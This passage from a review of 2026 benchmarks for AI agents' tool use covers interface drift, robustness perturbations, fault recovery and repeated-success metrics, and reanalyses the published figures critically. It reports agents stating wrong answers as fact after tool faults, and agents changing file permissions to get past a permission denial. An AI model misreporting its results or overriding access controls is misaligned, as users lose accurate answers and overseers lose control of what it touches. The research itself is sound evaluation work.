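MiniMax M3's score fell by 20 points when the short list was replaced with eight search results, but by only 8 when it was replaced with the whole catalogue. Missing tools were therefore a bigger problem than having too many. The 8-point loss is uncertain, since each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points and only one model was tested with the full catalogue. The effect of a missing tool is much clearer, as the models succeeded in only one of 1,905 attempts at tasks where the search had missed a necessary tool.

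Poor search also hides differences between models. The gap between the best and worst models was 16.7 points with the short list but only 6.0 with four search results. A developer who compares models using a weak search engine may wrongly conclude that they are equally good.

### MCPEvol-Bench

DynamicMCPBench freezes its servers so that changes can't affect the scores. *MCPEvol-Bench*, also from July 2026, tests the effects of such changes. To learn how real servers change, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) first tried 1,869 remote servers listed on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also compared 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in the first versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% had been removed.

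Many old server versions no longer run, so Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to simulate the developer. In each round, Claude picked one of 11 kinds of change and edited a server's code. Four kinds add, replace, remove or reorganise tools, four mainly change arguments, and three only rewrite descriptions. Claude had to preserve what the server could already do, and DeepSeek-Chat wrote test cases to check the new version.

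The benchmark has 123 servers and 201 tasks. Agents attempted each task with the original servers, after three rounds of changes, and after five. They always saw the current descriptions, with about 26 tools per task, and didn't have to search for any. DeepSeek-Chat rated how well they completed each task on a scale from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues also calculated a score that rewards stability:

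ECS = (1/|U|) Σ (μᵤ − σᵤ), summing over all tasks u in U,

where μᵤ is the average of a task's ratings at the three stages and σᵤ is their standard deviation.

| Model | Original | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | 6.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | 5.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | 5.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | 4.32 |
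| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | 3.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | 4.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | 3.56 |

The top three models scored almost the same on the original servers, but GPT-5.4 then lost 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 14.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only about 5%. Some weaker models hardly changed, perhaps because they had completed so little of each task to begin with.

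Among the agents in the top three, mistakes in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%, while trouble choosing a tool or writing a valid call rarely increased. In one task, the user wanted morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted city names and returned every train between the two cities, but its new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent used that other tool, searched between only one station in each city, and missed the other trains. Its rating fell from 10 to 5, although the new description was accurate and the old call would still have worked.

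Adding a tool did the most harm, lowering a task's rating by an estimated 0.96 points. Rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 0.81, while removing arguments made almost no difference. These estimates are rough because when a server had undergone several changes, Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally among them.

Liu and colleagues interpret the decline as a failure to adapt, but each run started afresh with the current descriptions, so the agents had no earlier version to adapt from. A simpler explanation is that the tasks were written for the original servers and tried out on them, so almost any change was likely to lower the scores. The check with real older versions supports this explanation. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current servers and 6.63 with older ones. If servers simply became harder to use as they grew, GPT-5.4 should have scored higher with the older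 versions, unless those versions lacked features that the tasks needed.

Under either explanation, a prompt tuned to one version of a server may work less well with the next, so it makes sense to rerun tests after each update. Giving GPT-5.4 a memory of past work raised its final rating from 6.24 to 6.71, but Liu and colleagues didn't report the memory's effect on the original servers, where it might have helped just as much.

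### Learning a tool by trying it

When a tool's description is missing or wrong, an agent can still experiment with the tool. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that someone could describe fully but hasn't from tools, such as search engines, whose behaviour even their makers can't fully describe. It also proposes ToolObserver, a method in which an agent attempts a task, a second model reads the record of the attempt and rewrites the tool descriptions, and the agent tries again with the new descriptions.

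ToolObserver worked well for simple functions from BFCL. When GPT-5 had the real descriptions but no function names or arguments, it kept calling the functions without arguments and solved none of the tasks. It solved 86% of them with ToolObserver and 95% with perfect documentation.

ToolObserver was much less successful when the tools differed only in quality. In a chess test, GPT-5 chose before each move which of three chess engines to consult, without knowing that they differed in strength. With a correct description, it always chose the strongest. After learning from earlier games, it did so 29.1% of the time, less than the one third expected by chance. Its rating still rose from 1572 to 1756, but it reached 2341 with the correct description. A weak engine is harder to detect than a missing argument because it returns a legal move that looks much like a good one, rather than an error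 that usually shows what is wrong.

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder et al., 2026) gave agents even less information. Its 28 tools for managing a simulated computer had names such as "fn_efc8", and agents learned a tool's arguments only from the error after a wrong call. Each agent had to complete five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions per task. In other conditions, a quarter of the tools swapped names between tasks, 15% of valid calls timed out, or the agent had only ten actions to finish after triggering a time limit. The table shows how often agents completed all five tasks.

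| Model | Real names | Hidden names | Names change | Calls time out | Ten-action limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% | 65% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 35% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
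| Average of 15 models | 93% | 32% | 23% | 26% | 19% | 3% |

Each model had 20 runs per condition, so one run changes a score by 5 points. The best models could clearly work out unfamiliar tools without descriptions. GPT-5.4's low scores partly reflect its tendency to end runs early, which caused all its failures with hidden names.

Toh and colleagues also looked at how agents recovered when names changed. There is an efficient method, because the seven affected names always swap in a circle. Suppose the agent's notes list the file reader as fn_a, but fn_a now tests the network. If the notes list the network tool as fn_b, the agent should try fn_b next, then continue in the same way until it finds the file reader. This takes at most six extra calls. A task needs four of the 28 tools, and 21 keep their names, so the expected number of extra calls is

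6 × (1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4)) ≈ 4.25,

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. In its successful runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed roughly 18 extra actions after each change. It couldn't always have used the efficient method, since it had tried only about 21 of the 28 tools by the end of the first task. But the agents generally searched by trial and error, and more reasoning mostly led to longer searches.

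Real updates seldom swap tool names in a circle, so failing to notice such a swap is not a practical weakness in itself. Changes combined with timeouts are more realistic, and an agent facing both can't easily tell whether a tool has changed or is temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.4 eventually retried 58.6% of calls that timed out when timeouts were the only difficulty, but 43.6% when all three difficulties were present. Letting agents keep written notes on the tools and on successful procedures helped. With all three difficulties, notes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 20% to 50%. But notes can also preserve outdated beliefs. When names changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more runs with notes but called tools by their old names slightly more often.

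## Whether performance survives changes in wording, interface and results

A model that handles the Boston request should still handle it when the customer words it differently or the airline renames an argument. Robustness is how well performance holds up under changes that leave the correct action the same. Researchers test robustness by deliberately making such changes, called perturbations.

Some changes in wording, interface or results alter the correct action, so a model that acts as before will be wrong. For example, if the customer leaves out the booking number, the model may have to ask for it. Benchmarks don't always separate these changes from ones that leave the correct action the same, so a model can lose marks for sensible behaviour.

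### Where a change can enter

| Where it enters | In the flight example | What the model should now do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's wording | "Could you put me on a Saturday morning flight instead of Friday's? It's K7M2QX, to Boston." | The same |
| Tool names and schemas | "booking_id" becomes "reservation_code" | The same, using the new name |
| Returned data | The flight search returns its fields in a new order, or without departure times | The same if the times are still available somewhere, otherwise say that they are missing |
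| Faults during running | The flight search times out | Try again, use another tool, or tell the customer |

Faults often test a model's ability to recover by finding a new correct action, as well as its robustness in the strict sense. A Princeton study of repeatability also compares paraphrases with faults.

### The robustness ratio

A simple summary divides a model's accuracy with the change by its accuracy without it:

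robustness ratio = A_perturbed / A_unperturbed

A ratio of 1 means that the change did no harm overall, but a weak model can have a high ratio despite solving few tasks. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 400 tasks, then repeated the tasks with an error that a retry would clear. Qwen3.5-397B solved 42.00% of the tasks without the error and 42.25% with it, for a ratio of 1.01. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 77.00% to 49.00%, a ratio of 0.64, but still solved more of the disrupted tasks than Qwen. A model that already fails most tasks has fewer successes to lose, so the ratio should be reported with both accuracies.

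Counting only the tasks that a model solved before the change removes this advantage, but some of those tasks would fail the second time even if nothing had changed, because models vary from run to run. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured this variation by repeating tasks without any fault, and found that two runs of the same model left the records in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A researcher who compares a faulty run with a single normal run may therefore blame the fault for ordinary variation.

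### Rephrased requests and similar tools

RoTBench (Ye et al., 2024), an early robustness test for tool use, altered the names and descriptions of tools and arguments increasingly heavily, until some no longer indicated what the tool did. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, point out that developers usually control these names and can keep them informative. This objection is fair for an airline's own assistant but weaker for one connected to third-party servers.

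Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor instead tested the effects of how users word their requests and which similar tools a search step returns, neither of which a developer can easily control. They took 200 single-turn items from BFCL and had Llama 3.1 70B rephrase each request without changing its meaning. One of the researchers checked 50 of the rephrased requests and found no change in meaning. In a separate condition, they kept the original requests but added about three related tools per item, written by language models. Software removed any new tool that was too similar to the right one. The table shows accuracy under BFCL's tree check for six of the models.

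| Model | Original | Rephrased request | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |

Rephrasing requests lowers scores much more than adding similar tools does, mostly because of how the answers are graded. One request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the answer key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The rephrased request said "Miami,FL", so models passed "Miami, FL" and were marked wrong. Mismatched values like this accounted for 70–90% of the errors on rephrased requests. If they caused the same share of the drop, a typical loss of 14 points would shrink to between 1 and 4 without them, about the same as the loss from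 adding similar tools. Some of the mismatches may be real mistakes, though, so the true loss could be larger.

*Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) similarly reports that some conditions that seemed to lower BFCL scores by at least 3 points changed them by less than 3 when software converted the outputs to a standard form before scoring.

The errors with similar tools were more often real. One model, asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, requested the whole league table instead of using the tool that looks up a single team. The net losses are small, but they combine new errors with corrections. Although Qwen2.5-72B had a net loss of only two items, the published breakdown of its new errors (29% of one kind and 71% of another) is possible only if there were at least seven. With the extra tools, it must therefore also have got at least five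 items right that it had previously got wrong, probably by chance.

### ToolRobustBench

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor changed only the input the model receives before it makes a call. In *ToolRobustBench*, published in August, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) also changed the results the tools return. They wrote 40 simple tools that always return the same result for the same arguments, and used 16 of them in the main test. In one task, the request is for directions from a hotel to an exhibition centre by metro, "not just the time". The model has to choose the route tool over a similar one for travel times, and the correct result includes a distance of 9 km and a duration of 22 minutes.

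The perturbations come in four families, with 14 types in all:

- *Interface*: obscure tool names, vaguer descriptions, or descriptions that make neighbouring tools look alike.
- *User intent*: indirect wording, vague details, distracting context or contradictory wishes.
- *Returned data*: a rearranged structure, missing fields, corrupted values or competing answers.
- *Runtime*: an unavailable service, conflicting attempts or unreliable error reports.

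Each type has a light, medium and heavy version. Seven models attempted 48 tasks in every version, for 14,112 perturbed attempts.

Zheng and colleagues locate each failure at one of four stages: choosing the tool, understanding its schema, filling in the arguments, or handling what the tool returns. A fifth measure is whether the whole task succeeded. Software identifies the visible error, then traces it back to the earliest stage that could have caused it. For example, if a model passes the wrong arguments because it picked the wrong tool, the failure counts as one of tool choice. To check these attributions, they examined 98 failures and found that correcting the blamed stage would have saved the task in 71 of them.

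The table shows success rates averaged over the three strengths. The overall score is the average of the four families, and the ratio is that score divided by the success rate without changes.

| Model | No change | Interface | User intent | Returned data | Runtime | Overall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 96.8% | 78.5% | 56.8% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0% | 92.6% | 80.9% | 51.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 0.75 |
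| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 85.6% | 78.1% | 50.3% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 0.72 |
| Qwen-plus | 100.0% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 38.0% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 90.0% | 74.8% | 48.1% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.7% | 95.8% | 78.3% | 31.9% | 61.6% | 66.9% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 64.8% | 66.4% | 0.69 |

The ratio again favors a model with a low baseline score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a better ratio than Qwen-plus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both of those models score higher on the perturbed tasks.

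Every model did worst when the returned data changed. Even light changes to the data lowered average success to about 62%, while heavy interface changes lowered it only to 84%. Success was lowest, at 14%, when fields were missing.

However, some of the tasks with missing fields may have no recoverable answer. A human reviewer checked 60 of them and found that the damaged result still contained at least part of the answer in all 20 light cases, 14 of the 20 medium ones and only 7 of the 20 heavy ones. Together, the seven models solved just one of the 48 heavy tasks. When the answer is gone, a good assistant would say so, but the benchmark gives credit only for the original answer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the tasks aren't systematically unrecoverable, which is convincing for the light and medium versions but not for the heavy ones. Still, excluding the tasks with missing fields would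 raise the average for returned data only from 45.5% to about 56%, which would still be the lowest of the four families.

The user-intent and runtime scores also measure more than robustness. When a user's wishes contradict each other, only one reading is scored as correct, though asking the user might be better. In the runtime tasks, the expected result can change, and the model must also judge whether the call succeeded, why it failed if it did, and whether to retry. Models were right about whether to retry 95% of the time but gave the right final result only 74% of the time.

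Knowing the stage at which a tool call fails can help a developer choose a remedy. GPT-5.4-mini solved 21 of 30 tasks with altered interfaces, and all 30 when each obscure tool name had a clear alias beside it. On 30 user-intent tasks, where most failures came from choosing the wrong tool, telling the model to reason carefully about arguments made no difference.

Zheng and colleagues also combined changes from two families. Average success with the medium versions was 45%, compared with 62% for the harder of the two changes alone. They interpret this as an interaction between the changes, but two independent changes would also lower success more together than either would alone. If the changes were independent, multiplying their average success rates would predict roughly 55% success for the medium versions and 21% for the heavy ones. The observed rates were 45% and 20%, so only the medium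 versions suggest an interaction.

### When an interface drifts

ToolRobustBench's obscure names are harsher than most real updates. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (October 2026), Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy tested milder changes that leave a tool's function the same. They added outdated examples or marketing language to descriptions, renamed and reordered arguments, and added distractor tools. The answer key used the new argument names. To check whether these changes were realistic, they compared them with 11 entries in the Notion and Stripe changelogs. Six entries matched the changes to descriptions or arguments, and three resembled the added tools.

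On 300 conversations from a benchmark called DICE-Bench, each kind of change had this effect on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Argument names and order | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One distractor tool | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

Renaming and reordering arguments reduced the number of tasks completed by only two out of 300. Adding a distractor tool reduced it by 14, but each task originally had only one tool, so the distractor also introduced the need to choose. Adding tools was also the most harmful kind of update in MCPEvol-Bench.

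In the proposed repair, software checks each call against the current schema after the model writes it. If the call names no tool, the model tries again with the list of available tools. If the call is still invalid, the model gets the specific errors and one chance to correct it. The repair raised accuracy on the altered DICE-Bench tasks from 71.7% to 81.3%, and on 200 more heavily altered BFCL items from 58.0% to 80.5%. Simply trying again raised the two scores only to 72.7% and 61.0% in separate runs. The repair broke no correct calls, but it used between a third and a half more tokens.

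Of the 45 BFCL items that the repair fixed, the model had already failed 12 with the original interface, so part of the gain has nothing to do with drift. The repair also depends on mistakes that a schema can reveal. Nearly all of the tasks that Qwen lost to drift involved invalid or incomplete calls, whereas GPT-5's errors in FuncBenchGen almost always had a valid structure. Stronger models, and harnesses that already enforce the schema, will probably gain less. GPT-4o-mini's BFCL score fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%, and the repair brought it back to 86.0%, a gain that could be due to chance.

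### Sensitivity to format

A model's performance may also depend on the format in which it receives tool descriptions or writes calls. BFCL version 4 tests this but doesn't count the result towards the overall score. EvalScope doesn't run this test, so developers who use that toolkit won't see the result.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares calls written as JSON with calls written as program code on 309 BFCL version 4 items. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 78.6% with JSON and 77.0% with code, a difference well within the margin of error. But the effect varied by type of item. Code lowered accuracy on parallel calls from 85.5% to 71.4%, largely because three OpenAI models encoded line breaks wrongly, and raised it from 73.1% to 83.0% on live items with several functions to choose from.

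A format error can also stop a call from running. In Kraishan's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote calls as ordinary text about 1.8 times per run, and the harness never ran them.

### Recovering from tool errors

The most informative recovery experiment of 2026 is ToolMaze, the June benchmark by Zhu and colleagues that supplied the example for the ratio. Its software builds a graph of tools and lists every valid path through it before a language model writes the user's request. The researchers therefore know which alternatives remain when a tool fails.

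A fault can be explicit, such as an HTTP 404 error, or implicit, such as a negative number of items in stock. It can be temporary, affecting only the first call to the tool, or permanent, affecting every call. The model should retry after a temporary fault and switch to another tool after a permanent one. If there is no other way to complete the task, stopping counts as success. Each cell for a fault gives success with an ordinary prompt, then with a prompt that warns of failures and outlines ways to recover.

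| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary wrong data | Permanent wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% / 75.5% | 27.0% / 39.5% | 5.8% / 27.8% | 6.0% / 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% / 65.3% | 30.0% / 42.5% | 6.8% / 43.3% | 9.0% / 34.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% / 44.3% | 22.8% / 25.3% | 9.5% / 9.3% | 7.3% / 9.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% / 48.8% | 18.8% / 24.0% | 3.3% / 9.5% | 2.3% / 6.0% |

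GPT-5.5 averaged 31.2% across the four faults with the ordinary prompt and 43.6% with the warning.

The warning almost eliminated Claude's loss from temporary errors, so its poor ratio evidently came less from an inability to recover than from often not doing so unprompted. Wrong data did far more harm. Gemini improved from 6.8% to 43.3% with the warning, which shows that many of the wrong values were detectable, but it still failed more than half of those tasks.

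Zhu and colleagues also measure recovery separately from final success:

recovery rate = runs in which the model dealt correctly with the fault / runs in which it met the fault

With the warning, the average recovery rate was 81% for temporary errors and 38% for permanent ones, but only about 28% for temporary wrong data and 18% for permanent wrong data. Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 points higher on undisturbed tasks, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. This comparison is only suggestive because it covers six models, three of them from the Qwen family.

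Kraishan's October study measured whether agents notice a fault separately from whether they recover from it. It ran six models on 24 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, with one fault injected per run. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. Only a missing tool clearly changed the final records, with agreement falling from the usual 63.3% to 39.9%. The wrong values hardly affected the records, but an agent can leave the records correct and still tell the user something false.

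Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, checked what agents report. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. In 2,100 runs, the final answers were divided as follows:

| Model | Wrong or unsupported answer given as fact | Failure without a false answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
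| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek but gave more than three times as many false answers, a difference that a success rate alone would not show.

False answers were most common when a tool returned only part of the data, at 38.3%, compared with 15.3% when it denied permission. In one case, an agent added up half of the rows in a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but that term is too harsh for a correct sum of incomplete data. Telling agents never to make up a value lowered the overall rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% but did not lower the rate for partial data, presumably because the agents didn't detect that anything was missing.

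The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their non-reasoning counterparts, though they recovered about equally often. Kraishan's measurement may explain much of the disagreement, because it counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. A reasoning model that worked around a fault without mentioning it would have been counted as missing it.

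Remedies work much better for visible errors than for wrong data. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested automatic retries on the weakest of five agents. Retries raised its success after timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%, but with out-of-date data it still succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten. Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model supervise the agent, while software compared the final answer with the tools' results. This lowered the rate of false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but the rate for partial data was still 32.1%, down from 38.3%. The comparison can miss these errors because an answer computed from incomplete rows still matches the rows the agent received.

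For the same reason, an agent can safely plan ahead only if its failures are visible. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that reconsidered their plan after every result with agents that planned all their calls in advance and replanned only when a call failed. On well-defined questions, the second method was equally accurate and used a third to a half of the tokens. But it would not replan if a call returned a plausible wrong value, because the call would not register as a failure.

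How an error is reported can also affect whether a model recovers from it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that five of six small and medium-sized open models retried after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases when the error appeared only in the tool's result. When the software repeated the error in a new user message, with a sentence on whether to retry, correct the call or stop, success on ToolMaze's explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for larger ones. Success on Kraishan's tasks did not measurably change.

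Retrying can also cause harm. If the rebooking tool times out, the airline may already have changed the Boston flight and charged the $85, so a second call could charge the customer again. Woo and colleagues therefore consider a retry appropriate only when repeating the call is safe. The model can check this by looking up the booking first.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as recovery when a tool denies permission. Woo and colleagues expect the model to stop and tell the user. Kaynar and colleagues, in an additional test, let agents change the permissions on the blocked files, and DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions is useful if they were set by mistake, but it would be a security breach if someone had set them to keep the agent out.

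## Whether success can be repeated

An airline's online assistant handles thousands of requests, many of them nearly identical. If it moves a customer's Boston flight correctly once, the airline also needs to know whether it would do so again with the same message, tools and records. An average success rate doesn't show this, because the failures could fall on the same tasks every time or on different ones.

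### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k and pass^k extend CAR-bench's two measures from three attempts to any number: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k do. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability θ and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k and pass^k = θ^k.

With one attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

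Researchers don't know θ, so they run the task n times and count c successes. They then calculate how likely it is that k runs drawn at random from those n include at least one success, or consist only of successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent moves the flight correctly in 13 of 20 runs. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the runs, of which 715 contain only successes and 35 contain only failures. Pass^4 is therefore 715/4,845, or about 14.8%, and pass@4 is 1 − 35/4,845, or about 99.3%. A benchmark reports the average over all its tasks.

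The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether failed attempts are harmless. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works. An airline can't rebook a customer ten times and keep the best result, so pass^k is usually more relevant for tools that change records.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose both succeed in 60% of all runs. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others, so its pass^8 is 60%. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. The airline could find out which requests the first agent can't handle and send them to a person, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, because any request might fail.

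Real agents fall between these extremes. Microsoft (2026) ran GPT-5.1 five times on each STATE-Bench task, and the model succeeded all five times on only about 30% of the travel tasks.

Even a perfect record is limited evidence, because an agent that fails one time in seven still has almost a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The record also applies only to the system that produced it, so *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends retesting the affected parts after any change to the model, a prompt or a tool.

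### Thinkingbox

The largest test of repeated success is Thinkingbox, which Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. It has 507 tasks set in five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking service, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each task, for 10,140 runs per model.

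The agent receives a set of tools, the company's policy and an opening request. GPT-5.4-mini simulates the user and reveals further facts only when the agent asks. In one shop task, the customer wants a membership upgrade to get free shipping and can supply a name and an email address. The records return to the same starting state before every run, so one attempt can't affect the next.

Software compares the final records with the single correct outcome, as τ-bench does, and fails the run if anything is wrong, missing or extra. In 30 tasks, a model judge also checks one property of the agent's final message, such as whether it revealed confidential hotel information. In the other 477, the final message doesn't count.

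As in τ-bench, many failures look like successes. In one example from Microsoft, an agent confirmed a guest's special request but left that field of the booking empty. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models. In 81% of them, the agent made at least one call to a tool that can change records and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error.

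The table shows how many of the 507 tasks each model solved in all 20 runs, in only some, and in none, next to the pass^20 that Li and colleagues report.

| Model | Average success | Reported pass^20 | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
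| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 25.36% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Most of the reported pass^20 figures are somewhat too high. The estimator above gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to compare, so Li and colleagues used (c/n)^k instead. With this formula, a task with 19 successes in 20 counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36%, although the agent failed it once. Kimi-K3 solved 68 of 507 tasks every time, which is 13.4% rather than the reported 17.60%. The figure for Claude Opus 5 equals the share of tasks it solved every time, 241 of 507, so Li and colleagues probably calculated it differently. The gap between the two models is therefore larger than reported.

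If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5 and the runs independent, its chance of solving a given task 20 times in a row would have been 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. For Kimi-K3, it would have been about 0.0015%. Neither model would have been likely to solve even one of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs. If each model had instead solved each task either every time or never, its pass^20 would have equalled its average success rate, which was 66.50% for Claude Opus 5 and 57.37% for Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 5 is much closer to this second case, while Kimi-K3 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on most tasks.

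GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the hypothetical pair of agents with equal averages. Their average success rates differ by only one percentage point, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it solved on every attempt. It also had 147 tasks that it never solved, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3. A company that could test each attempt on a copy of its records and keep a correct one might prefer Kimi-K3, whose pass@20 of 93.89% was the highest of all. For unattended work on live records, GPT-6 Astra would be the better choice, provided the company knew which tasks not to give it.

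Broken tasks can't explain most of the consistent failures. Claude Opus 5 failed 106 tasks on every attempt, but Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so at least 75 of the 106 are solvable. Claude Opus 5 may have misread the same rule in the same way each time.

Some of the scores probably understate what the models can do. For most models, Li and colleagues set reasoning effort to medium and limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short. They also counted errors in connecting to the model as failures.

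The simulated user adds some variation too, since its wording changes from run to run. Two model judges flagged 6.3% of its follow-up messages as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked, so the true rate may be lower.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Software sorted each failed run into one of four types. These are the averages over 14 models:

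- *Tool usage* (79.9%): a tool returned an error, rejected a call or found nothing, and the agent didn't recover.
- *Wrong update* (10.3%): the agent changed something but left the records wrong.
- *Incomplete resolution* (7.0%): the agent ended with a question open, a confirmation missing or a contradictory answer.
- *No change* (2.9%): the agent looked things up but never made the change the task needed.

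In a typical tool-usage failure, a bank employee with read-only access to an application asked for permission to edit. The policy required a new access request, but the agent tried to grant the permission directly, and the tool returned a message that the employee already had access.

The share of failures attributed to tool usage is probably inflated, because the software checks for it first. If an agent fails to find a record and later updates the wrong one, the run counts only as a tool usage failure. This matters most for the strongest models, since 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's are classified this way. A developer who wants to know why these models fail still has to read the conversations.

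### Training on the outcome

Li and colleagues also used the pass-or-fail verdict as the reward for reinforcement learning. They trained three Qwen models on separate tasks, mostly choosing ones that the untrained model solved in some attempts but not in others. If a model always passes or always fails a task, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model learns little from it.

| Model | Training tasks | Average success before | After |
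|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 187 | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 168 | 32.94% | 53.17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 157 | 5.65% | 13.33% |

Training on fewer than 200 tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate above those of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. But Li and colleagues report only average success for the trained models, so readers can't tell whether training made success more repeatable. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B solved 415 tasks only some of the time. Its average could have risen because it learned to solve many of these reliably or because it became slightly more likely to solve each one. Only the first change would help an airline much.

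### The Princeton study

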